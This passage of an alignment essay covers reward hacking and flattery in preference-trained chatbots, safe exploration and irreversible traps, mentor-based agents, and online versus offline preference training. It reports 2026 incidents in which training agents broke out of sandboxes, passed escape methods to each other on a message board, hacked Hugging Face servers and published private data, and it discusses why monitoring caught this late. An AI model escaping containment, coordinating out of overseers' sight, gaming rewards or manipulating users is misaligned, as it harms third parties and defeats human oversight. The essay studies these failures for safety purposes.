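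Longer conversations don't remove the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising, while a separate measure of quality improved at first and then declined. Both kinds of training taught the chatbots some of the same tricks, including asking several questions at once and offering the user a set of options. Quality stayed high when the researchers added penalties for such tricks as they discovered them. Rewarding a chatbot for asking questions doesn't train it to use the answers. In this way, the chatbots resemble the agent that walked over to the mother to hear information it already had.

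### Planned bias and learned habit

The experiments can be explained without planning, although an agent that foresaw that flattery would earn approval and chose to flatter could also produce all of this behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that a similar shift happens without any planning when developers leave the chatbot unchanged, generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. If 30% of replies agree with the user and agreement always scores higher, the best of four will agree 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time.

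Williams and colleagues looked for planning directly by letting their trained chatbots write private notes before replying. Some notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but it was far more noticeable that the notes had become justifications for whatever training had rewarded, even though the training had never used written reasoning. The training method also found its tactics by chance, by sampling replies at random and reinforcing the ones that users liked. I read this as evidence of a learned habit, though the chatbot applied it only to users who seemed likely to reward it.

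The theory of rigging applies even if we call the behaviour a habit. The agents in the grid also learned by trial and error. The one that avoided both parents had found that certain moves earned more reward, and it didn't need to understand why. A riggable process rewards biased behaviour, and any sufficiently thorough training method can find that behaviour.

The distinction affects what developers should expect next. A habit should be strongest in situations that resemble the training conversations, and it can include only tactics that the chatbot tried. A planner could invent a new tactic the first time it was useful. Developers could tell them apart by giving a trained chatbot an unfamiliar way to raise its ratings, such as control over when the user gets the feedback form, and seeing whether it waits for a good moment to send it without further training.

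## What exploration can destroy, and how to limit it

If people notice in time that an agent has learned a one-sided view of their values, they can still correct it, but they cannot undo a trap, which is a situation the agent can never leave.

Suppose the robot finds six unlabelled settings on its owner's old boiler. Five heat the house, some better than others, and the sixth cracks the boiler beyond repair. A bandit player can safely try every option once, but a robot that tries every setting once is certain to crack the boiler. If it chooses the order at random, it has a 50% chance of doing so within three tries. Anything it has learned about the other settings is then useless.

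A series of sensible gambles can end the same way. Suppose the robot's work is worth 1 a day, and each new method it tries has a 95% chance of permanently raising this by 10% and a 5% chance of permanently reducing it to nothing. One try raises the expected reward to 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 a day, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the gamble, and it will take the next one for the same reason. After twenty tries, its expected reward is about 2.4 a day, but there is a 64% chance that its actual reward is zero. The average is high only because the reward is about 6.7 a day in the other 36% of cases.

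Traps are a particular problem for learning values, because the agent often gets the evidence as it does the damage. If the robot shreds a bundle of old letters, its owner's distress will show how much she valued them. But she had only one bundle, so the lesson can help only with other things that resemble the letters in relevant ways.

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that environments are *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Leike uses a similar assumption about recovering from mistakes to prove that an agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero under Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, giving likelier hypotheses a better chance, and acts for a while as if it were true.

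### Why some agents must try everything

Without such an assumption, the prospects are much worse, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that they eventually do as well as possible whatever world they are in. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is rescaled so that 1 stands for the highest reward forever. If *V*\* is the best value available to the agent after its history *h*, and *V*^π is the value of the policy it follows, the requirement is that

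*V*\*(*h*) − *V*^π(*h*) → 0

with probability 1, in every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate.

Cohen and colleagues show that even this requirement is dangerous, though it seems modest. It compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position, so an agent in a trap satisfies the requirement by doing as well as it can there. Researchers already knew that agents with a stricter guarantee, which compares them with what was possible at the start, will fall into traps.

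They need one assumption about the real world, which they call No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, so no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent may still get the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often.

Suppose there is a red button in the cellar that the robot could press on any day. The proof that it must keep pressing the button goes like this:

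1. Suppose the robot has pressed the button ten times and never presses it again.
2. Imagine a second house that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh press, which brings the highest reward forever. A program could generate this house too, so the robot's guarantee covers it.
3. Since the robot never presses the button an eleventh time, it sees the same things in both houses and behaves the same way in both.
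4. In the second house, pressing the button would be worth 1 on any day. But the robot's value there stays below 1 by some fixed amount, because its value in the real house does and the two lives are identical.
5. So the robot falls short of the best possible value forever in the second house, which contradicts its guarantee. It must therefore press the button an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on without end.

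The argument also works for longer plans, such as carrying a candle to the attic and lighting it there. If the robot keeps getting chances to carry out some plan of fixed length, it will carry out that plan infinitely often.

To prove the theorem, take any event, such as the robot's destruction, and suppose that the robot keeps finding itself in situations where some plan would cause the event with a probability of at least ε. It will carry out such a plan again and again, and the probability that the event has not happened after *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. It approaches zero as the attempts continue, so with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible because the chances to cause it run out.

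Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of doing so only by losing a great many other abilities. They also prove a version of the result for agents whose shortfall has to vanish only on average. For such an agent, either the event happens or the chances to cause it stop making up a steady share of its time.

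The theorem also applies to events that people in the house may care about more, such as the robot burning it down. The robot will eventually do this unless it loses the means. The owner may be able to prevent the fire by locking up the matches permanently, but she would also have to remove the means for every other disaster the robot could cause.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets no time limit, so an asymptotically optimal robot might serve a family safely for a century before it tries the candle in the attic. The No Heaven assumption also leaves a small gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that if people promised an agent nearly maximal rewards forever, an agent able to recognise this could stop exploring, but its policy would then be more or less frozen. All the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even where the assumption fails.

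The most important exception is an agent that does not aim for asymptotic optimality. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Such a child is not asymptotically optimal, because there is a possible world in which he should have jumped.

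Some artificial agents give up in the same way. In Cohen and colleagues' example, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives nothing until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that B never gives a reward and a 25% chance that it gives one from the first day. With a discount factor of 0.9, sticking to A is worth 0.5. Trying B once on the first day is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, so the agent should try it. But if the agent tries B on day 100 and gets nothing, the chance that B will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent goes back to A for good, even though B might have doubled its reward from day 101.

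The theorem rules out one way of making exploration safe, which is to guarantee that the agent will eventually find the best policy and trust it to survive until then. It doesn't show that learning values by acting is fatal, because a robot learning about its owner doesn't need to be optimal in every world that a program could generate. It only needs to learn enough about her, in a world its designers already know something about. An agent with a weaker guarantee can survive, but somebody has to decide what it may leave untried.

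### Handing over the choice

An agent can let someone who knows the dangers make the risky choices. In Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the agent starts out knowing neither, so this is a special case of the assistance game. Each delegation can teach the agent what the advisor values and which actions are safe.

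Kosoy proves that such an agent can get most of the achievable value if it plans far enough ahead and the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. The advisor may make mistakes, but they must become rarer as the plans get longer. A reader explains how much rarer in a comment on the post. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose little by doing so, and delegates otherwise. With a stricter limit on that expected loss, it loses less by acting alone but delegates more often, and delegating to an imperfect advisor also loses some value. For a plan of *t* steps, the best balance leaves both losses at roughly *t*^(2/3)/β, where β measures how rational the advisor is, so β must grow faster than *t*^(2/3) for the losses to vanish.

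The advisor can also become corrupt, for instance if the agent manipulates the human or takes over the line of communication. The guarantee allows for this only if the advisor avoids corruption as though it were the worst possible outcome. Kosoy considers the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong, but shows that some knowledge of the traps is essential. If an action is a trap in one possible world and necessary for success in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, no agent can be sure of doing well in both.

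An advisor who only has beliefs about the world can pass those on instead. The agent then eventually does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. If the owner wrongly thinks bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, the robot will inherit her mistake, and it will also avoid anything she wrongly fears.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trusted to avoid the disasters that matter. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it thinks best or lets the mentor choose, and the probability of deferring depends on how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while. It learns about the world and the mentor's habits at the same time.

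Mentee's starting beliefs leave it only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. By then it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do. If Mentee were consistently doing worse than the mentor would, it would notice and change its behaviour, so in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. A few squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and others held traps that gave −30 at every step after the agent entered them. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

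Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it may misjudge an action the mentor never took and walk into a trap. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter agent, also due to Kosoy, that takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This works in worlds with a limited number of fully visible states. It would be of little use in a house, where the same situation rarely occurs twice.

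A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, which interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up. But people avoid many dangerous things because they would never think of doing them. The owner has never run the tumble dryer with a tin of wood varnish inside, and if she saw the robot carrying the tin into the laundry room, she might not realise what was about to happen.

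### Assuming the worst

An agent can also be pessimistic. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works, finds the lowest expected reward that any of them gives each action, and picks the action for which that figure is highest. Cohen and colleagues list this among earlier approaches to safe exploration. Cohen and Hutter combined pessimism with a mentor in separate work from 2020.

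To see what pessimism adds, suppose the robot finds an unlabelled bottle of brass polish. It thinks there is a 98% chance that the polish will improve the candlesticks, which is worth 1, and a 2% chance that it will ruin them, which is worth −20. Using it has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, so Mentee would sometimes go ahead. A pessimistic robot that judges actions by the worst hypothesis with a probability above 1% values using the polish at −20 and leaves the candlesticks for its owner to polish. If she uses the bottle and the brass shines, the robot can drop the bad hypothesis and do the job itself next time.

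The choice of threshold matters a great deal, because a robot that ignored hypotheses below 5% would use the polish, while one that took every conceivable hypothesis seriously would do almost nothing. Some hypothesis always predicts disaster, even from dusting the shelf. Pessimism also protects only against dangers that are among the robot's hypotheses. And if the owner never opens the bottle, the robot never learns whether the polish works. Nor will it run trials that could teach it about her values, such as painting the study green, because it can always think of a reason why she might hate the result.

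### Practice where mistakes do not last

Developers of driving software let it crash in simulation, where a crash does no damage. This works to the extent that the simulator contains the traps of the real world. A robot trained in a simulated house without a shredder learns nothing there about shredders. Values are harder to learn this way, because a simulated owner likes what her programmers thought a real owner would like. Practice with her can teach the robot how to ask questions and respond to corrections, but not anything about the real owner that the programmers didn't know.

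Cohen and colleagues compare exploration to growing up in a home where parents have removed the worst dangers, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child leaves home, it is supposed to have learned enough to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Another approach on their list limits the agent to actions after which it can probably return to its present state. This excludes most traps, but it also excludes useful tasks such as cooking, which changes the ingredients irreversibly. A robot following this rule therefore needs to know which irreversible changes its owner minds, which depends on her values.

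### Learning right and wrong with few wrong acts

All these methods would be more practical if an agent could learn more from each mistake. After one reprimand for taking a coin from a shop, a good learner avoids theft in general, while a bad one might avoid only that coin or that shop. How well an agent generalises depends on which actions it treats as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and 200 others rated how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program received a fixed table of similarities but no ratings. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions using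 Thompson sampling and saw that action's average rating with a little noise added. Any action rated below 50 counted as bad. The program learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers kept the other 25 for a test without further feedback.

The study compared a program that used the human similarity ratings with one that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length.

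| Similarity table | Bad actions while learning, out of 1,000 | Bad actions in the test, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 38 | 18 |
| Length of description | 594 | 438 |

The measure of similarity has to match what the agent is trying to learn. When the researchers rewarded the programs for choosing long descriptions, the program with the human table made 72 bad choices while learning, and the one with the length table made 31.

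Comparing an agent that shares human ideas of similarity with one that counts letters makes the effect look as large as possible. Wynn and colleagues also took similarity tables from 20 language models, which agreed only loosely with the human table (rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.40). Programs with more human-like tables made fewer bad choices in the test (a correlation of −0.69) but slightly more while learning about morality (+0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that these programs chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer rated near 0, so their bad choices did less serious harm even though there were more of them. Counting the actions rated below 50 is therefore a crude measure of safety.

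Human-like similarity did not help with every quality that people rated. Programs with more human-like tables were no better at learning how difficult people found each action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. A household robot could face the same problem, because it has to learn what its own owner minds, and she may differ from the average of twenty strangers.

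When nine chatbots played the same game directly, they chose almost no bad actions, and the worst averaged about three. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots' earlier training on human preferences. This suggests that reading and earlier feedback can teach a system enough before it acts to remove much of the need for risky trials.

The experiment had no traps, because a bad action only resulted in a low score and the program could choose again. In a real house, 38 bad actions are far better than 594, but one of the 38 could be irreversible, such as shredding the letters.

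### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

During training and testing in 2026, agents at AI companies got into computer systems that their developers had meant to keep them out of. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several research models in May and June, none of which it ever intended to release. It trained them by reinforcement learning on computer tasks inside *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual machines. In many of these tasks, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. The agents found ways to get both and left each other messages explaining how.

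In July, OpenAI tested the models' ability to attack software, with safeguards deliberately reduced. Agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board, reached the internet again, and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

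The clearest case of exploration in training occurred in May and June. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The break-in happened during a test, but on this account the agents had already learned the behaviour by exploring during training.

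This account of the training comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. In a fourth case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so no barrier failed when it took a series of unauthorised actions.

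None of these four cases happened in training, but training may have shaped the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as part of the problem, because models can learn in them that cheating earns reward. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward cheating. It also admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

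The agents were not asymptotically optimal, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain what they did. But the calculation behind it shows why isolation is difficult. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the sandbox each time it attempts a task. Over 100,000 attempts, the chance that no agent finds the gap is about one in 22,000. If agents can tell each other about the gap, only one of them has to find it.

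The incidents also show that a trap for people may not be a trap for the agent. Some agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public collection. Nobody can be sure of undoing that once others have had a chance to download the data, but the agents lost nothing and carried on with their tasks. An agent that explores cautiously only to protect itself will not avoid losses that fall only on other people, unless its goal includes avoiding them.

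### Pauses and safety cases

Both companies stopped part of their training in response. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI also required its strictest security for all work on Astra, its next major model, and kept a significant share of that work paused until the work met the new standard.

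Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier environments in which it trained them by reinforcement learning. The trade outlet OODA Loop reported that most of this training had resumed by the beginning of September, but that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

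OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the agents automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Even if it worked perfectly, a 30-minute alarm would be too slow for harm that takes five minutes. It would still have been a great improvement this summer, when the alert that led to the discovery of the break-in came on July 19, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26. An internal team had already seen some of the unauthorised access and messages in late May, but the people who handled the resulting security problem in July didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Supervision failed in the way Cohen and colleagues' argument about vetoes would lead us to expect, because somebody saw the behaviour but the people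 in charge did not recognise the danger.

A pause gives developers time to repair the faults they have found. A *safety case* would require them to argue, before going ahead, that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. This definition is too narrow for agents that learn by acting, because it covers only deployment. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the July break-in, so a safety case written only for release would not have covered it.

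For a training run, the argument would have to show which real systems the agents could reach if the sandbox failed, what behaviour the training might reward by accident, and how quickly someone with the authority to stop the run would learn of a problem. It would also have to address tasks that may have no solution, because OpenAI's agents went furthest outside their limits on such tasks. Developers could reduce that danger by rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, provided they can tell whether it is really stuck or gave up too early.

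## Whether trained models must try new behaviour to learn preferences

The agents that left their sandboxes in 2026 were running commands on computers, whereas developers usually teach a chatbot people's preferences by having it write answers for someone to compare. The training claim is that people must judge the model's own new answers, not just a fixed collection of old ones. Researchers can test this by training one model on its own new answers (*online* training) and another on a fixed collection (*offline* training).

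### The pull of the reference model

Preference training begins with a *reference model*, which has usually learned to give reasonable answers by imitating examples. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model assumes that people choose the first with probability e^*r*₁/(e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). An answer with an advantage of 1 therefore wins about 73% of its comparisons. The developers then look for the policy π that maximises

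E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *y* is an answer from the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The term KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the policy's own answers, and it is 0 if the two behave identically.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, give the standard formula for the best policy:

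π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The flattery example used the same formula with β the other way up. Here a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point, so β = 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 in that example.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her apologise to her brother. The reference model nearly always writes a stock apology, worth 0 to her, but one time in a million it writes a letter worth 1. A policy that always wrote this letter would diverge from the reference model by log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so the penalty would be 13.8β.

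| β | Penalty for always writing the good letter | Probability of the good letter under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 99.8% |

The letter's reward is 1, so always writing it gives a net gain only if the penalty is below 1. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 brings the penalty below 1, and the chatbot goes from rarely writing the letter to writing almost nothing else. In this sense, β controls the balance between constraint and exploration.

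But the formula assumes that the reward of every answer is already known. A developer who samples from the reference model will need about a million tries on average to see the letter once, and has a 37% chance of not seeing it in the first million. Lowering β allows the chatbot to move further from the reference model, but doesn't reveal which answers have a high reward. It also makes mistakes in the reward model more harmful. If the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to a rare piece of nonsense, the best policy at β = 0.05 will write the nonsense 99.8% of the time.

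### Feedback that stopped too early

An early test of the training claim used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. While the agent practised to earn more of the reward predicted by a model, a person compared clips of its current behaviour, and the model adjusted to fit those comparisons. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another. Backflips would have been hard to demonstrate or to specify in a reward function, but a person can easily tell which of two clips looks more like one.

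The researchers then collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program made the comparisons using each task's true score, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Agents with only early feedback did badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally kept repeating. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed as it trained, and a reward model fitted to the early clips captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns.

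Both groups of agents were free to try new things in the game. The agents given only early feedback failed because nobody judged what they tried later. But the early clips came from agents that had barely begun to learn, which is about the worst fixed collection a developer could choose. The experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do with a fixed collection that included skilled play.

### New answers and old judgments

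Offline training became popular for language models because it is simpler and needs less computation. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express an answer's reward as β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) plus a constant. The language model can then serve as its own reward model, and developers can fit it directly to a fixed set of comparisons.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether a chatbot loses anything by learning only from a fixed set of answers. They used four collections of answer pairs: one for summaries, one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, and one from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A large model, used in place of human judges, chose the better answer in each pair. The offline chatbot trained directly on those choices.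 For the online chatbot, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same choices. The chatbot then wrote new pairs of answers as it learned, and the smaller model chose the better answer in each pair.

The online chatbots reached a higher peak in all four tasks, and generally did better at any given divergence from the reference model. The researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so the advantage was probably not due to tuning. Online training uses more computation, and they did not try to equalise this. Both kinds of chatbot improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from the reference model, as tends to happen when models are over-optimised for an imperfect measure.

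Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations. One was that the online chatbots benefited from a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair an online chatbot had trained on, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline chatbot on them. This helped little except on Chat Arena, where the offline chatbot came much closer to matching the online one. Without shuffling, the offline training would have been identical to the online run. Heavy shuffling hurt performance, though a little did not. The order seems to have mattered because each pair resembled what the chatbot was likely to write at that stage of training.

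The quality of the old answers did not explain the offline chatbot's weaker performance either. When both answers in every pair came from a fully trained online chatbot, the offline chatbot improved only slightly on its starting point. It did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the reference model, because it was then learning about the kind of answer it already gave.

The offline chatbots classified pairs of answers less accurately than the separate preference models did, which was another possible explanation for their weaker answers. But the offline chatbots that classified more accurately did not write better answers, and the online chatbots, which wrote the best answers, classified the original pairs no better than chance.

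The researchers also replaced the training method with a simpler one that only imitates the winning answer. The gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks, but on Chat Arena offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high divergence. With this method, shuffled online data also worked about as well as online training, so the range of answers may explain more of the gap in this case. The gap narrowed slowly as the chatbots grew, up to 16 times larger.

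The online chatbots learned nothing new about the large judge's preferences, because the smaller model had only the original comparisons to learn from. They gained from practising on their own answers. This supports the part of the training claim that a model must produce new behaviour, but not the part that people must judge it. There is some evidence for the second part, because the preference model became less accurate as the chatbot's answers moved away from the original pairs, so a developer who trains for long enough will need fresh judgments.

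### How much the data must cover

*Coverage* is how fully a dataset includes the best policy's behaviour. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), which is a million for a policy that always writes the good letter. *Global coverage* requires this ratio to be at most some number *C* for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/*C*. *Local coverage* requires a limit only for policies within a certain divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while online training with a reward model needs only local coverage.

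An example with three answers, adapted from their proof, shows the difference. The reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a chatbot trained by DPO underestimates the reward of each by 0.02. With β = 0.1, it gives each with probability 0.5 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 41%. The remaining 18% goes to C, which could be anything, including an insult. Nothing in training corrects this, because C never appears in the data and DPO applies its penalty only to answers that do. A chatbot trained online would sometimes write C during training and incur the penalty, which is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives.

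Real language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so the ratio is usually finite but can be enormous. The proof for online training also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. If they lie between −*R* and *R*, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2*R*/β, so local coverage has to hold only up to that distance. The policy then falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to *C*√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards.

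This guarantee is weak for the woman who wants to apologise. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 20. A policy that always writes the good letter has a divergence of 13.8, so local coverage must include it, and *C* is at least a million. The theorem helps explain how online training avoids strange answers missing from the data, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find an excellent answer.

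Song and colleagues also designed a hybrid called HyPO, in which a chatbot learns from old comparisons, as in DPO, but also writes new answers during training. Nobody judges the new answers, which are used only to measure and limit the chatbot's divergence from the reference model. On a summarising task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the hybrid raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from about 69 to 49. Full online training with PPO still achieved a higher win rate, but a chatbot can evidently gain something from trying new answers even without feedback on them.

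### When online training never finds the better answer

Online training can also fail, because a model that samples its own answers may keep giving the same ones. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this with only two possible answers. The better answer is worth 1 and the worse one is worth 0.5. The reference model gives the better answer with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small. The argument goes like this:

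1. In each round of online DPO, the current model writes two answers, a judge compares them, and the model trains on all the comparisons so far.
2. At the start, both answers are almost certain to be the worse one.
3. Comparing an answer with itself reveals nothing, so the data give the model no reason to change.
4. The next round therefore begins with the same model and the same slim chance of finding the better answer.

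If training runs for up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, there is at least about a 37% chance that every version of the model scores at least 1/8 below the best possible score. That limit is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 and 36 billion when β is 0.005. A penalty this low would let the model switch to the better answer, but the model has to come across that answer first. Offline DPO fails in the same example for the same reason.

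Xie and colleagues call this way of sampling passive exploration. Their remedy, called XPO, adds one term to the quantity that DPO minimises:

α Σ log π(*y*ᵢ),

where the *y*ᵢ are answers that the reference model gave in earlier rounds and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising it makes the model less likely to give those familiar answers, unless the comparisons support them. The lost probability has to go to other answers. If one of these turns out well, the comparisons reinforce it, and if not, they push the model back. This is an old principle in reinforcement learning known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, by which an agent treats what it hasn't tried as promising until it learns otherwise.

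The number of rounds XPO needs grows with *coverability*, which measures how hard it is for the best possible sampling method to cover the candidate policies, regardless of how well the reference model covers them. In the two-answer case, choosing by coin toss covers both answers, so coverability is at most 2 however rarely the reference model gives the better one. But if exactly one of a million unrelated answers is good, and the model could learn to favour any of them, coverability is a million and the search is still long. Deliberate exploration saves time when trying one answer reveals something about others.

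The experimental evidence for XPO is thin. Xie and colleagues trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with a preference model as judge. The added term raised its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3% to 29.4%, and its score on another, Arena-Hard, from 24.9 to 27.2. They warn that repeating the training with different random numbers can change such results by 3 to 4 points. They also took both answers in each pair from the current model, although according to their own theory this can prevent proper exploration when β is small.

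### Counting what the model has already tried

Bai and colleagues reward novelty more directly. Their method, COPO, gives a bonus of 1/√(*N* + λ) to an answer that has appeared *N* times before, where λ is a small constant. A new answer gets a larger bonus than a familiar one. Chatbots rarely write exactly the same answer twice, so COPO estimates *N* with a small network that recognises similar answers.

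Every time an answer appears, the program tosses a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the result from the answer. The best prediction is the average of that answer's tosses. After one appearance, the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After 100 appearances, the positive and negative tosses mostly cancel out, and the square is 0.01 on average. After *N* appearances, the square is about 1/*N* on average, so the program can estimate the count from the network's prediction. Tossing several coins each time makes the estimate more reliable.

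After three rounds, one chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.9% with the bonus, compared with 22.2% for online DPO. A second chatbot's rate was 35.5% with the bonus, compared with 33.2%. The second chatbot's rate was lower when the bonus was five times as strong (34.8%) or a tenth as strong (33.8%). The first chatbot's answers also became noticeably longer in the last round, and its length-adjusted rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages long answers because they are more likely to be new. If so, the bonus is training the chatbot to write long answers, which the judge may not prefer.

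COPO also uses the model from each round as the reference model for the next, which weakens the penalty. In the apology example with β = 0.1, the first round could raise the good letter's probability from one in a million to 2.2%. A second round that measures divergence from the new model could raise it to 99.8%, the same as a single round with β = 0.05. Updating the reference model while keeping β fixed therefore allows much more change over all of training, which matters if the change affects the model's goals. In their experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the original reference model throughout.

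Coverage can improve during training even without a bonus if partly right answers earn some reward. This would happen if the good letter had two useful features, naming what the woman did wrong and offering to put it right, and each added 0.5 to the reward. If each feature appears independently in one stock apology in a thousand, both appear together in one in a million. A few thousand samples will probably include several letters with one of the features. If the reward model learns the value of each feature from these, the best policy at β = 0.1 will include each feature about 13% of the time and both about 1.7% of the time. In the next round, the chatbot will need about 60 tries to produce the good letter. If neither feature earns any reward without the other, letters with only one feature don't help the chatbot learn, and finding the good letter still takes about a million tries.

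### Where fixed data are enough

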